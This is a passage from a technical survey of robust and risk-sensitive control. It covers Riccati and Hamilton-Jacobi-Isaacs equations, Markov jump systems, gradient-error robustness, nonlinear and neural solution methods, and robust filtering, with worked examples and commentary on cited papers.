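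which is the robust Riccati equation with $\theta=\tau$ and a heavier weight on the state. If it has a solution $P\ge0$, the designer uses $u=-R^{-1}B^\top Px$. Then for every disturbance with $|h|\le|Ex|$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12x^\top Px \;\le\; -\tfrac12\left(x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru\right),$$

and integration shows that the total cost is at most $\tfrac12x(0)^\top Px(0)$. Engineers call this *guaranteed-cost control*.

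The inequality again implicitly penalizes the opponent. It subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}|h|^2$ from the opponent's payoff and adds back $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}|Ex|^2$, the largest penalty possible within the bound. A suitable $P$ exists for small enough $\tau$ whenever some linear controller keeps the gain from $h$ to $Ex$ below 1, which is the small-gain condition.

The bound is tight where $|Ex|=\tau|D^\top Px|$. With one state variable, a single $\tau$ makes it tight everywhere. In the example with $\kappa=5$, the equation becomes $0=8+25/\tau+2p-(1-\tau)p^2$. Its solution is 14.2 at $\tau=0.2$ and 13.9 at $\tau=0.6$. The minimum is 12.6, at $\tau\approx0.40$, and equals the exact value. In the two-state example, the bound is tight along the first axis at $\tau=1$ and along the second at $\tau=\tfrac13$. A compromise of $\tau=\tfrac12$ overstates the opponent's term by 25 per cent along the first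 axis and 8 per cent along the second. In practice, the designer solves the Riccati equation for several values of $\tau$ and keeps the one with the lowest guaranteed cost from the initial states that matter.

### Noise that grows with the state

Noise can be stronger when the state is larger, as with the price of an asset, whose fluctuations are roughly proportional to the price itself. Let

$$dx=(Ax+Bu)\,dt+Cx\,dw,$$

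with one Brownian motion $w$ and a constant matrix $C$. If the designer minimises the expected cost, the second-order term of the HJB equation is $\tfrac12x^\top C^\top V_{xx}Cx$. With $V=\tfrac12x^\top Px$ it becomes $\tfrac12x^\top C^\top PCx$, which is quadratic, and the Riccati equation merely gains the term $C^\top PC$.

Noise proportional to the state changes the control law, unlike noise of constant strength. For $dx=(x+u)\,dt+cx\,dw$ with running cost $\tfrac12(8x^2+u^2)$, the optimal gain $p$ satisfies $0=8+(2+c^2)p-p^2$. It rises from 4 without noise to 4.7 at $c=1$ and 7.1 at $c=2$, because reducing the state now also reduces the noise. Certainty equivalence therefore fails even for a risk-neutral designer.

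Risk sensitivity adds the term $\tfrac\theta2|\sigma^\top V_x|^2$ with $\sigma=Cx$, which for a quadratic $V$ is

$$\tfrac\theta2\left(x^\top C^\top Px\right)^2.$$

This is a polynomial of degree four, and nothing else in the equation can cancel it. In the one-dimensional example, the exponential criterion is also infinite for every $\theta>0$ under any linear control $u=-Kx$. Under such a control, the state is $x(0)$ times the exponential of a Gaussian variable. For $x$ to be of size $e^m$ over some stretch of time, the noise must make an excursion proportional to $m$, which has probability roughly $e^{-bm^2}$ for some constant $b$. The cost of such a run is of order $e^{2m}$, and the criterion weights the run by the exponential of that cost, which grows much faster than the probability falls. A controller that keeps the criterion finite, if there is one, must be nonlinear.

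In the equivalent game, an opponent penalized for relative entropy chooses a disturbance $h$ that enters through the same channel as the noise, so it moves the state by $Cxh$. As the state grows, the same $h$ moves it further for the same penalty. If the disturbance instead enters through a constant matrix $D$ while the noise is $Cx\,dw$, the game under expected cost still has a quadratic value.

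Xiang and Shi (2026), in *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint*, solve an expected-cost game of this second kind with Riccati equations. In their model, the state, the control and the disturbance can all affect the strength of the noise. If the disturbance $h$ adds noise $Fh\,dw$, the second-order term contains $\tfrac12h^\top F^\top PFh$, and the penalty must outweigh it, so $\gamma^2I-F^\top PF$ must also be positive definite. Otherwise the opponent could raise the cost without limit by making the system noisier.

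### Random changes of regime

Some systems switch abruptly between linear models, for instance when a component fails or a stock market turns from rising to falling. A *Markov jump linear system* has a finite number of regimes, each with its own matrices $A_i$, $B_i$, $D_i$, $Q_i$ and $R_i$, and jumps from regime $i$ to regime $j$ at rate $\rho_{ij}$. The designer observes the current regime, and each regime has its own value function $V^i$.

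In the game with expected cost, a possible jump adds the expected change in value,

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\rho_{ij}\left(V^j-V^i\right),$$

to the equation for $V^i$. If all the value functions are quadratic, so is this sum, and the result is a set of coupled Riccati equations:

$$-\dot P_i = Q_i+A_i^\top P_i+P_iA_i - P_i\left(B_iR_i^{-1}B_i^\top-\theta D_iD_i^\top\right)P_i + \sum_{j\ne i}\rho_{ij}(P_j-P_i).$$

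With the exponential criterion, the linear sum appears in the equation for $e^{\theta V^i}$ instead. Dividing by $\theta e^{\theta V^i}$ to return to units of cost turns it into

$$\frac1\theta\sum_{j\ne i}\rho_{ij}\left(e^{\theta(V^j-V^i)}-1\right).$$

For quadratic value functions, this equation contains the exponential of a quadratic function. Moon and Başar (2017) derive it in *Risk-sensitive Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems* and conclude that the quadratic guess fails, even though each regime is linear and has noise of constant strength. They also conclude that the risk-sensitive problem and the game are no longer equivalent.

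Their second conclusion depends on what the opponent may change. The variational formula for the exponential criterion allows the opponent any alternative model, including one with different jump rates. Changing a rate from $\rho$ to $\tilde\rho$ costs relative entropy at the rate $\tilde\rho\log(\tilde\rho/\rho)-\tilde\rho+\rho$, and

$$\frac\rho\theta\left(e^{\theta\Delta}-1\right) = \max_{\tilde\rho}\left\{\tilde\rho\,\Delta-\frac1\theta\left(\tilde\rho\log\frac{\tilde\rho}{\rho}-\tilde\rho+\rho\right)\right\}, \qquad \Delta=V^j-V^i.$$

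The maximum is at $\tilde\rho=\rho\,e^{\theta\Delta}$. So the exponential problem is still equivalent to a game, but one in which the opponent can also make harmful jumps more frequent. Moon and Başar also rewrite the coupling term as a maximisation over modified jump rates, but they compare the problem only with the game in which the opponent disturbs the state.

The paper's smallest example has a stable regime with coefficient $-0.2$ and an unstable one with coefficient $0.4$. All weights, noise strengths and jump rates are 1. At $\theta=\tfrac12$, the coupled Riccati equations of the expected-cost game converge to $P_1=1.43$ and $P_2=2.01$ over a long horizon. If these gave the value functions of the exponential problem, the opponent would multiply the rate of jumping into the unstable regime by 1.2 at $x=1$ and by 39 at $x=5$. Far from the target, a risk-sensitive designer has to treat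 the unstable regime as almost certain to arrive at once, while the expected-cost game keeps the jump rate at 1 everywhere.

Moon and Başar also argue, mistakenly, that the coupling term becomes infinite as the risk sensitivity $\theta$ goes to zero, so that the problem does not approach the ordinary expected-cost problem. In their formula, the term is a sum over all regimes, including the current one. The coefficients add up to zero, so the parts that grow as $\theta$ goes to zero cancel. Since $(e^{\theta\Delta}-1)/\theta$ tends to $\Delta$, the limit is the linear coupling of the expected-cost problem.

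They find no small-noise limit either, because it would require the value functions of different regimes to coincide, and they rule this out because the regimes have different matrices. But in that limit the opponent can switch regimes with almost no penalty. This should make the value functions merge, leaving a game in which the opponent also influences the regime.

### Uncertainty about the gradient of the value function

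So far the designer has doubted the model but trusted the value function computed from it. In a large problem the value function is itself an approximation, often a neural network fitted to data, and its gradient can be less accurate than its values. One way to allow for this is to let the opponent add an error $e$ to the gradient, with $|e|\le\varepsilon$. The HJI equation becomes

$$-V_t=\min_u\max_{h,\,|e|\le\varepsilon}\left\{\ell(x,u)+(V_x+e)^\top\left[f(x,u)+\sigma h\right]-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2\right\},$$

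plus the usual second-order term if there is noise. For given $u$ and $h$, the worst error points along $f+\sigma h$ and contributes $\varepsilon|f+\sigma h|$. The equation is therefore an ordinary HJI equation with the running cost

$$\ell(x,u)+\varepsilon\,|f(x,u)+\sigma h|.$$

Without noise, $f+\sigma h$ is the velocity of the state, and the integral of its length is the distance the state travels. A designer who allows for an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in the gradient therefore acts like one who trusts the gradient but adds a penalty of $\varepsilon$ per unit of distance. With noise, the penalty applies only to the drift.

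In the linear-quadratic problem, this charge rules out a quadratic value function for every $\varepsilon>0$. Suppose $V=\tfrac12x^\top Px+c$. Far from the target, the charge is $\varepsilon|Mx|$ up to a constant, where

$$M=A-BR^{-1}B^\top P+\theta DD^\top P$$

describes the motion under the worst disturbance. The other terms are quadratic or constant. They could balance a term that grows in proportion to the distance only if $M$ were zero, and then the state would never return to the target.

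For small $\varepsilon$, write $V=V_0+\varepsilon V_1$, where $V_0$ is the quadratic solution of the robust problem. With a discount rate $\beta$, collecting the terms of first order gives

$$\beta V_1 = (V_1)_x^\top Mx+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\left(DD^\top (V_1)_{xx}\right)+|Mx|.$$

So $V_1(x)$ is the expected discounted integral of $|Mz|$ along a path $z$ that starts at $x$ and follows $dz=Mz\,dt+D\,dw$.

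One example is $dx=(\tfrac12x+u)\,dt+dw$ with running cost $\tfrac12(x^2+u^2)$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\theta=0.4$. The quadratic part satisfies $0=1+0.9P-0.6P^2$, so $P=2.243$ and $M=-0.846$. The noise makes $V_1$ smooth and flat at the target. Its slope rises towards $0.846/0.946=0.89$ with distance from the target, so $V_1$ eventually grows like $|x|$.

The effect on the control is easy to get wrong. The larger slope of $V$ alone would call for a stronger control, but $u$ also changes the speed directly, and speed now costs money. For positive $x$ outside a small region around the target, the minimisation gives

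$$u=-2.243x+\varepsilon\left(1-V_1'(x)\right).$$

The slope $V_1'$ never reaches 1, so the control is weaker than the linear law. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ the difference is about 0.03 far from the target and larger nearer to it. Within roughly 0.3 of the target, the designer only cancels the drift that would occur under the worst disturbance and does not try to return the state to the target, because the remaining gain is smaller than the penalty for moving the state.

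Greater distrust of the model reduces this correction. Raising $\theta$ from 0.4 to 0.8 changes $M$ from $-0.85$ to $-0.58$, so the state returns more slowly under the worst disturbance, and the limiting slope of $V_1$ falls from 0.89 to 0.85.

In two dimensions the correction can also depend on direction. Let $A$ have the rows $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and $(-0.1,\,0.3)$, with unit weights, a separate control for each state, noise of strength $\tfrac12$ in each state, $\beta=0.1$ and $\theta=0.2$. The ratio $|Mx|/|x|$ then lies between 0.94 and 0.96 in every direction, so the contours of $V_1$ are almost circles. The value function is not quadratic mainly because of how the correction grows with distance. If a numerical solution on a square grid sets the slope of $V_1$ to zero at the edges, instead of about 0.9, the contours bend into rounded squares, which are an artifact of the boundary condition.

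It is the bound on the error that destroys the quadratic form, and a soft penalty restores it. If the opponent pays $|e|^2/(2s)$ for the gradient error, with $s>0$, the maximum over $e$ is $\tfrac s2|f+\sigma h|^2$. In the linear-quadratic problem the extra running cost is then

$$\tfrac s2\,|Ax+Bu+Dh|^2.$$

The speed charge contains products of $u$ and $h$, which Qiu and Yong allow in their games, and the Hamiltonian remains a quadratic form. It must still be strictly concave in $h$, so $\gamma^2I-sD^\top D$ has to be positive definite. If this matrix has a negative eigenvalue, a large disturbance along the corresponding eigenvector increases the speed charge by more than the penalty on the disturbance, and the opponent can make the value infinite.

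The equation with the hard bound also lacks a complete theory for these examples. A uniqueness proof for bounded value functions does not cover them, because their value grows like $|x|^2$. The error $e$ is harder to interpret than $h$. It does not correspond to an alternative model of the system, so data about the system would not reveal it, and relative entropy does not measure it. The designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ from what is known about the approximation method.

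Gradient errors arise naturally in *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, where one neural network, the critic, estimates the value of each action in each state, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor can exploit errors in the critic's slope, which makes learning unstable. Adding the penalty $|f+\eta\sigma\sigma^\top V_x|$, with a weight of 0.01, to the actor's training objective made the TD3 algorithm steadier on a simulated pendulum. Over ten random seeds and 200,000 training steps, the modified version learned reliably, while standard TD3 failed on some seeds and its average performance repeatedly collapsed. The benefit did not clearly extend to errors in the system itself. When noise disturbed the trained controllers' actions, the average performance of standard TD3 fell slightly less steeply than that of the modified version, although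 its results varied much more between seeds.

These runs are weak evidence for the theory of gradient errors. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the factor multiplying the gradient was only 0.001. Unless the critic's gradient was very large, the added term was close to a simple penalty on the pendulum's estimated speed, and many other ways of discouraging fast motion might stabilize learning just as well. The method was compared only with standard TD3, so the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

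## Nonlinear systems: local quadratic solutions and approximate methods

For most nonlinear systems, the HJI equation has no closed-form solution. Near an equilibrium, the quadratic solution of the linearized game is correct to leading order. Farther away, the designer has to approximate the solution, and each method has different trade-offs.

### A smooth solution near the equilibrium

Take the system $\dot x = a(x) + b(x)u + \sigma(x)h$ with equilibrium $x=0$ and running cost $\tfrac12(|c(x)|^2+|u|^2)$. Its linearisation has $A=a_x(0)$, $B=b(0)$, $D=\sigma(0)$ and $Q=c_x(0)^\top c_x(0)$. Assume that the linearised system is detectable and that its robust Riccati equation has a stabilising solution $P\ge0$. Van der Schaft proved that the nonlinear HJI equation then has a smooth solution $V\ge0$ in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, with

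$$V(x)=\tfrac12x^\top Px+\text{terms of third and higher order}.$$

The control $u=-b^\top V_x$ keeps the gain at or below $\gamma$ for every disturbance that does not drive the state out of the neighbourhood.

The proof tracks the state $x$ and the gradient $\lambda$ together. When both players act optimally, $x$ and $\lambda$ satisfy $\dot x=H_\lambda$ and $\dot\lambda=-H_x$, where $H(x,\lambda)$ is the optimised Hamiltonian. The paths that converge to the origin form a surface called the *stable manifold*, which has the same dimension as the state. This surface is tangent at the origin to the plane $\lambda=Px$, where $P$ is the stabilising Riccati solution. Near the origin, the surface therefore has exactly one $\lambda$ for each $x$, and this $\lambda$ is the gradient of the function $V$.

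The linear game also limits what smooth nonlinear feedback can achieve. If a smooth feedback gives the nonlinear system a gain below $\gamma$, its linear part does the same for the linearised system. So if no linear feedback achieves a gain below $\gamma$ on the linearised system, no smooth feedback can achieve it on the nonlinear one.

The higher-order terms follow one degree at a time from linear equations, by a power-series method that van der Schaft takes from D. L. Lukes. Add a cubic term to the earlier example, so that $\dot x=x-x^3+u+h$ with running cost $\tfrac12(8x^2+u^2)$ and $\theta=5/8$. The Riccati solution is still $p=8$, and the next step of the series gives $V_x\approx8x-4x^3$. With one state variable the HJI equation is a quadratic equation for $V_x$, so the exact answer is available for comparison:

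$$V_x=\tfrac83x\left[1-x^2+\sqrt{(1-x^2)^2+3}\right].$$

| $x$ | Exact $V_x$ | Riccati solution, $8x$ | With the cubic term, $8x-4x^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 4.62 | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 16.00 | −16.00 |

The control is $u=-V_x$. At $x=2$, the linear control is much stronger than necessary, but the higher-order approximation pushes the state away from the target. Adding more terms does not help at this point, because the series diverges for $|x|>\sqrt2$.

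### What limits the neighbourhood

In this example the exact solution exists everywhere, but the theorem does not say in advance how large the neighbourhood is. Van der Schaft shows how small it can be with the system $\dot x=u+xh$ and running cost $\tfrac12(x^2+u^2)$. At $x=0$ the disturbance has no effect, so the linearised system is just $\dot x=u$, and $P=1$ for every $\gamma$. The HJI equation, on the other hand, reads

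$$V_x^2\left(1-\frac{x^2}{\gamma^2}\right)=x^2,$$

which has a solution only for $|x|<\gamma$. The control $-x/\sqrt{1-x^2/\gamma^2}$ becomes infinite at the edge. Beyond it the opponent can cancel the control with $h=-u/x$, at a penalty no larger than the designer's own control cost, and hold the state where it is forever. If the designer asks for more robustness by lowering $\gamma$, the region shrinks in proportion.

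The linear control $u=-x$ also works near the origin, but only for $|x|<\gamma/\sqrt2$. Against it, the constant disturbance $h=1$ keeps the state constant. The running cost is then $x^2$ and the penalty is $\gamma^2/2$, so the opponent gains at every moment when $|x|>\gamma/\sqrt2$. Van der Schaft conjectured that the region where the HJI feedback works is always at least as large as the region where the linear feedback works.

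The stable manifold can also fold over, so that one state has several gradients $\lambda$. *Symplectic algorithms for stable manifolds in control theory* (2020) explains that, at the linear level, the Riccati equation rules this out through a condition on the stable eigenvectors of the linearised equations. A check at the origin cannot rule out folds farther away, where $V$ may develop the corners that viscosity solutions allow.

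### Linearising along a path

A robot that swings a pendulum upright passes through states far from any single equilibrium. Iterative methods linearise around a whole path instead, and improve the path and the controller together. In the discrete-time notation used earlier, one iteration has these steps:

1. Simulate the nominal model without noise under the current controls $\bar u_t$, which gives a path $\bar x_t$.
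2. Linearise the dynamics and expand the cost to second order around that path. The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $D_t$ now vary with time, and the cost has linear terms as well as quadratic ones.
3. Run the robust Riccati recursion backwards. Because of the linear terms, the value has the form $\tfrac12\delta x^\top P_t\,\delta x+s_t^\top\delta x$ plus a constant, where $\delta x=x-\bar x_t$. At each step, check that $I-\theta D_t^\top P_{t+1}D_t$ is positive definite.
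4. Change the controls to $u_t=\bar u_t+l_t+L_t\,\delta x$, where $l_t$ shifts the plan and $L_t$ is the feedback gain, and start again until the path settles.

Farshidian and Buchli (2015), in *Risk Sensitive, Nonlinear Optimal Control*, derived a continuous-time version and tested it on one simulated problem. A one-kilogram mass has three seconds to travel along the edge of a cliff, with random pushes ten times stronger perpendicular to the edge than along it. The dynamics are linear, so only the penalty for approaching the cliff needed approximation. They compared five values of $\theta$ between $-100$ and $45$; above 50 the computed policy was unstable. Positive values, which make the controller risk-averse, gave high feedback gains and a shorter path closer to the edge, while negative values gave low gains, a wider spread and a path further from the edge. A risk-averse controller can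 therefore move closer to danger, because it can reduce the spread by correcting deviations more strongly. Farshidian and Buchli call the work preliminary, and they compare gains and paths but not how often the mass falls.

Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm*, examined what such an iteration minimises. They consider a fixed sequence of commands. The iteration replaces the noisy path with its linear approximation around the noiseless one, so it uses a surrogate criterion that omits part of the effect of noise. For example, suppose the final state is $x=1-\cos(u+w)$, with unit Gaussian noise $w$ and cost $\tfrac12x^2$. At $u=0$ the derivative of the cosine is zero, so the surrogate cost is zero, but the true mean cost is about 0.18 and the exponential criterion is higher still.

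Roulet and colleagues penalise changes in the commands to keep the next path close enough to the old one for the linearisation to hold. The penalty is $|v|^2/(2s)$ for a change $v$, which amounts to adding $I/s$ to the control weight $R$. With a suitable step size $s$, the surrogate falls at every iteration. After $K$ iterations, the smallest gradient found is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt K$, plus an error that does not shrink with $K$. That error comes from the curvature of the dynamics and is zero for a linear system.

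This penalty does not repair a Riccati recursion that has broken down. Increasing $R$ either leaves $P$ unchanged or makes it larger, and a larger $P$ brings $I-\theta D^\top PD$ closer to losing positive definiteness. The designer has to lower $\theta$ instead, and may be able to raise it again on a better path. The convergence theorem avoids the problem by assuming that $\theta$ is small enough for every possible path.

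The experiments used simulations of a pendulum and a two-link arm. On the pendulum, the surrogate stayed close to an estimate of the true criterion from 100 random runs, and the penalty on changes made convergence smoother. Roulet and colleagues then gave each system one kick of random strength and averaged the cost over 100 runs. The risk-sensitive commands had lower costs than the risk-neutral ones, but on the arm, varying $\theta$ made no significant difference. A kick is an external disturbance, so these tests do not show how well the commands would work if the model had the wrong mass or friction coefficient.

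### When an exponential makes the equation linear

One class of nonlinear problems needs no linearisation of the dynamics. Let $dx=[f(x)+B(x)u]\,dt+\sigma(x)\,dw$ with running cost $q(x)+\tfrac12u^\top Ru$, where $q$ may be any function. Minimising over $u$ in the risk-sensitive equation gives

$$-V_t=q+V_x^\top f+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top V_{xx})-\tfrac12V_x^\top\left(BR^{-1}B^\top-\theta\sigma\sigma^\top\right)V_x.$$

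Only the last term is nonlinear in $V$. Now suppose that $BR^{-1}B^\top=\kappa\,\sigma\sigma^\top$ for some number $\kappa$. This *matching condition* is the one that Kataoka and colleagues assume: noise and control share channels, and control is cheap where the noise is strong. The substitution $\psi=e^{-(\kappa-\theta)V}$ then turns the equation into

$$-\psi_t=\psi_x^\top f+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top\psi_{xx})-(\kappa-\theta)\,q\,\psi,$$

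because the second derivative of the exponential produces a quadratic term that cancels the original one. The equation is linear, and its solution is an average over runs of the *uncontrolled* system:

$$\psi(x,t)=E\exp\left(-(\kappa-\theta)\left[\int_t^Tq\,ds+g(x(T))\right]\right).$$

Simulation can estimate this average without a grid. The estimate is poor if good outcomes are rare without control, because the few runs that reach them dominate the average.

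At $\theta=\kappa$ the quadratic term disappears, and $V$ is the expected cost of applying no control. The designer still acts, by moving down the slope of $V$. For $\theta>\kappa$ the exponent changes sign, and the average may be infinite. In the notation of Kataoka and colleagues, $\kappa-\theta$ equals $1/\lambda$ for a positive temperature $\lambda$, so their equivalence covers only $\theta<\kappa$.

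Under the matching condition, the designer is no longer free to choose $R$ based on how heavily control should actually be penalized. The cliff problem satisfies the condition if the noise acts as a force, because the noise variance is a hundred times larger across the path than along it, and the control weight is a hundred times smaller across the path than along it.

The *linearly solvable Markov game* is the discrete counterpart. Its players change the probabilities of moving from one state to the next directly, and pay for the change in divergence from a baseline. A robustness parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 plays the role of $\theta$, with $\kappa=1$. If $z=e^{-(1-\alpha)V}$, then

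$$z(x)=e^{-(1-\alpha)q(x)}\,E_0[z(x')],$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $E_0$ averages over the baseline transitions. Kinjo, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Robustness of linearly solvable Markov games employing inaccurate dynamics model*, tested the method with wrong models in two simulated tasks.

In the first task, the agent had to cross a grid whose shortest route runs along a narrow path between cells with a cost of 200. The designer's model had no wind, but in the tests wind sometimes blew the agent off course. With $\alpha=0$ or $0.5$ the agent took the short route, which was best without wind but had a very high cost with it. With $\alpha$ near 1 it took a detour, which had a much lower cost in wind. Part of the weakness at $\alpha=0$ comes from the formulation, in which the optimal transition probabilities can exceed anything the available actions produce, so the plan relies on control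 that the agent does not have.

The other task was to swing up a pole with one motor. Kinjo and colleagues designed the controllers for a mass of 1 kilogram and tested them with masses up to 2.5 kilograms. The controller with $\alpha=0.75$ was the most robust and also the best at the correct mass, while the one with $\alpha=1$ was not robust. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.75 or 0.9 also made swing-up times almost equal for the true model and two learned models, one accurate and the other crude and linear. Since $\alpha=0.75$ helped even when the model was right, it must also have compensated for errors in the fitted value function, and the experiment does not separate this effect from protection against a wrong mass.

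### A quadratic bound for a cone of nonlinear systems

The guaranteed-cost argument extends to nonlinear systems if the nonlinearity stays close enough to a linear function. A function $f(x,u)$ is *cone-bounded* if

$$|f(x,u)-Ax-Bu|^2\le\xi^\top\Delta\,\xi,\qquad \xi=\begin{pmatrix}x\\u\end{pmatrix},$$

for every state and control, with $\Delta$ nonnegative definite. The sine in the pendulum equation is an example. The ratio $\sin\varphi/\varphi$ lies between $-0.22$ and $1$, so $|\sin\varphi-0.39\varphi|\le0.61|\varphi|$ for every angle. This bound never expires, unlike a linearisation, but its nominal slope is 0.39 where the true slope near zero is 1.

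Patel and Chapman (2026), in *Risk-Aware Control of Systems with Quasi-Cone-Bounded Nonlinearities*, also allow an offset at the origin and a constant $\delta$ on the right side, which admits functions with a jump or infinite slope at zero. Write $M=(A\;\;B)$ and let $e$ be the deviation from the linear model. In the case without an offset or $\delta$, the inequality behind guaranteed-cost control gives, for any $\tau>0$,

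$$(M\xi+e)^\top P(M\xi+e)\le(1+\tau)\,\xi^\top M^\top PM\xi+\left(1+\tfrac1\tau\right)\operatorname{tr}(P)\,\xi^\top\Delta\,\xi.$$

The right side is quadratic, so a Riccati-type recursion yields a linear feedback and an upper bound on its cost. The controller depends on $f$ only through $A$, $B$ and $\Delta$, so the same bound holds for every function in the cone. The bound is therefore guaranteed under any model error that stays within the cone, as well as for a known nonlinearity.

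Their criterion adds to the expected cost a penalty on the variance of the next state, given everything observed so far, and so differs from the exponential criterion. Constant-strength noise contributes a fixed amount to this variance, so only noise that multiplies the state or the control changes the feedback. In a two-state example with a coarse quantiser, which rounds a signal to widely spaced levels, increasing the penalty cut the variance of the first state by almost half but raised the expected cost. The controller also had lower costs than a 1982 design for cone-bounded systems when the quantiser was coarse, and identical costs when the system was linear.

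For 1,000 states, 100 controls and ten time steps, a laptop computed the controller in 1.4 seconds. This test measured only computing speed, not how well the controller performs. At this size, the trace of $P$ can be up to 1,000 times its largest eigenvalue, so the cost bound may be very loose.

### Solving the equation numerically

The remaining option is to solve the HJI equation itself. A grid solver computes $V$ at each node from the values at neighbouring nodes, and suitable schemes converge to the viscosity solution as the spacing shrinks. The number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so grids are practical for only a few. *Perspectives on characteristics based curse-of-dimensionality-free numerical approaches for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2017) describes computing $V$ separately at each state of interest, which needs no grid and is easy to run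 in parallel. Covering a whole region still takes many points, though sparse grids can reduce the number in problems with up to about six dimensions.

*Max-plus* methods store $V$ as the maximum of many quadratic functions. When the designer's feedback is fixed, only the opponent optimises, and a dynamic programming step applied to a maximum of functions gives the maximum of the results for each function. If the Hamiltonian is the maximum of three linear-quadratic Hamiltonians, a Riccati equation can propagate each quadratic function under each of them. The computation needed for a single function grows only moderately with the number of state variables, but the number of functions triples at every step, so one function becomes 59,049 after ten steps. The method is practical only if most of these functions are redundant and the computer can discard them.

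A neural network replaces the grid with a flexible formula for $V$. Chen, Wang and Zhou (2024) apply one to the game with a soft penalty and discounted costs in *Optimal H∞ control based on stable manifold of discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*. They compute 1,500 paths on the stable manifold, starting near the equilibrium and extending backwards in time, and train the network to predict the gradient $\lambda$ from the state. Their example is the Allen-Cahn equation, a model of how two phases of a material separate, which they reduce to 30 states. Training took about 75 minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor. They also prove that if the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$ in a suitable sense, the gain is below $\gamma$ plus a term of order $\varepsilon$. The proof requires this accuracy throughout the region, but they measured the error only at 13,000 sampled points.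 The example is also relatively easy for a 30-state problem, because every state has its own control.

Most recent neural solvers address *reachability*, a game with hard bounds on the disturbance in which the opponent tries to force the system into an unsafe set within a given time. The designer can guarantee that the system stays at least a distance $V$ from that set, where distance is negative inside the set, so the opponent wins from any state where $V$ is negative. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the equation at randomly sampled states and times. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends this to systems for which the min-max over $u$ and $h$ has no formula, by solving it numerically at each sample. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable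 Safety-Critical Control*, avoid using the gradient of $V$ by working in discrete time, and report accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions.

A small error in the equation does not guarantee a small error in $V$. In the earlier exit problem, the false solution $|x|-1$ satisfies $0=1-|V_x|$ everywhere except at its corner. A network that rounds off this corner within a distance of 0.001 satisfies the equation at almost all randomly sampled points, yet gives an exit time of about $-1$ at the centre instead of 1. *ConDR* (2026) notes that in neural reachability, the network recovers the true value only as the error in the equation vanishes over the whole domain. Its method therefore trains the network towards a function that lies below the true $V$, so that mistakes label safe states unsafe rather than the reverse. This training does not prove that the network stays below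 $V$, which would require checking the whole domain. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) cites CARe, a method that does such a check and computes formal error bounds for learned reachable sets.

| Method | Size reached | What supports the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | a few states | convergence as the spacing shrinks |
| Pointwise solution with sparse grids | about 6 states | convergence as the grid is refined, for smooth enough $V$ |
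| Max-plus | depends on how many functions are redundant | error bounds that worsen with heavy pruning |
| Network on the stable manifold (Chen and colleagues) | 30 states | gain near $\gamma$ if the error is small everywhere |
| Neural reachability (Feng and colleagues) | 80 states | accuracy on benchmark problems |
| Quadratic cone bound (Patel and Chapman) | 1,000 states | a proved cost bound, possibly loose |

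The linear-quadratic game is still a useful test for such solvers because its exact solution is known in any dimension. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) uses the risk-sensitive regulator as such a test.

### Adversarial training as a sampled game

Reinforcement learning can approximate the same game from simulated runs. One network learns the control and another the disturbance, and they train against each other. Van der Schaft's 1992 paper gives an exact version of this procedure. It starts with a feedback whose gain is at most $\gamma$, solves for the worst-case disturbance against it, uses the resulting $V$ to compute a new feedback $-b^\top V_x$, and repeats. If every $V$ is smooth, $V$ never increases from one iteration to the next and the gain stays at most $\gamma$.

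In the earlier linear example with $\theta=5/8$, starting from $u=-7x$ gives successive feedback gains of 8.62, 8.07 and 8.001, which approach the exact gain of 8. The procedure cannot start from the standard regulator $u=-4x$, because the opponent can make its cost infinite. Adversarial training that begins with a controller tuned to the nominal model may face the same difficulty.

Training replaces both exact steps with noisy, partial ones. Each player's problem keeps changing while the other learns, and Feng and colleagues identify the resulting instability as a weakness of reinforcement learning for reachability. Fixing the opponent's policy does not solve this, because the best response to a fixed rule such as $h=5x$ may be to apply no control at all.

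The evidence is better for linear-quadratic problems, beginning with the convergence proofs of Zhang and colleagues. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) cites later work on two sample-based methods for the same problems, one derivative-free and one actor-critic. These proofs use the structure of the Riccati equation, so they do not apply to neural networks that control nonlinear systems.

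## Control when the state is only partly observed

Except in Doyle's counterexample, the controllers so far have measured the whole state exactly. Suppose now the controller receives only $y = Cx + v$, and the opponent chooses both the disturbance $h$ and the sensor noise $v$, incurring a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}(|h|^2+|v|^2)$. The opponent can then disturb the state and use the sensor noise to hide the effect from the controller.

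The benchmark is the Kalman filter, which computes the mean and covariance of the state given the measurements, assuming the nominal model and its noise statistics are correct. In LQG control, the designer can compute this filter without knowing the cost, and the feedback gain without knowing the noise statistics.

This separation fails against the opponent because the most harmful estimation error depends on the cost. If the designer cares more about position than velocity, an error in the position estimate can do more harm, so the filter has to take the cost into account. Yu and Yue (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game with Partial Observation*, study a game in which both players see the same measurements and neither controls the noise. The ordinary filter and separation still work in that game.

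### A robust filter

Estimation without control is the simpler case. Suppose the designer wants to estimate $Lx$ and requires that, starting from a known state,

$$\int_0^T|L(x-\hat x)|^2dt \;\le\; \gamma^2\int_0^T\left(|h|^2+|v|^2\right)dt$$

for all disturbances and sensor errors. The steady-state *H-infinity filter* has the same form as the Kalman filter,

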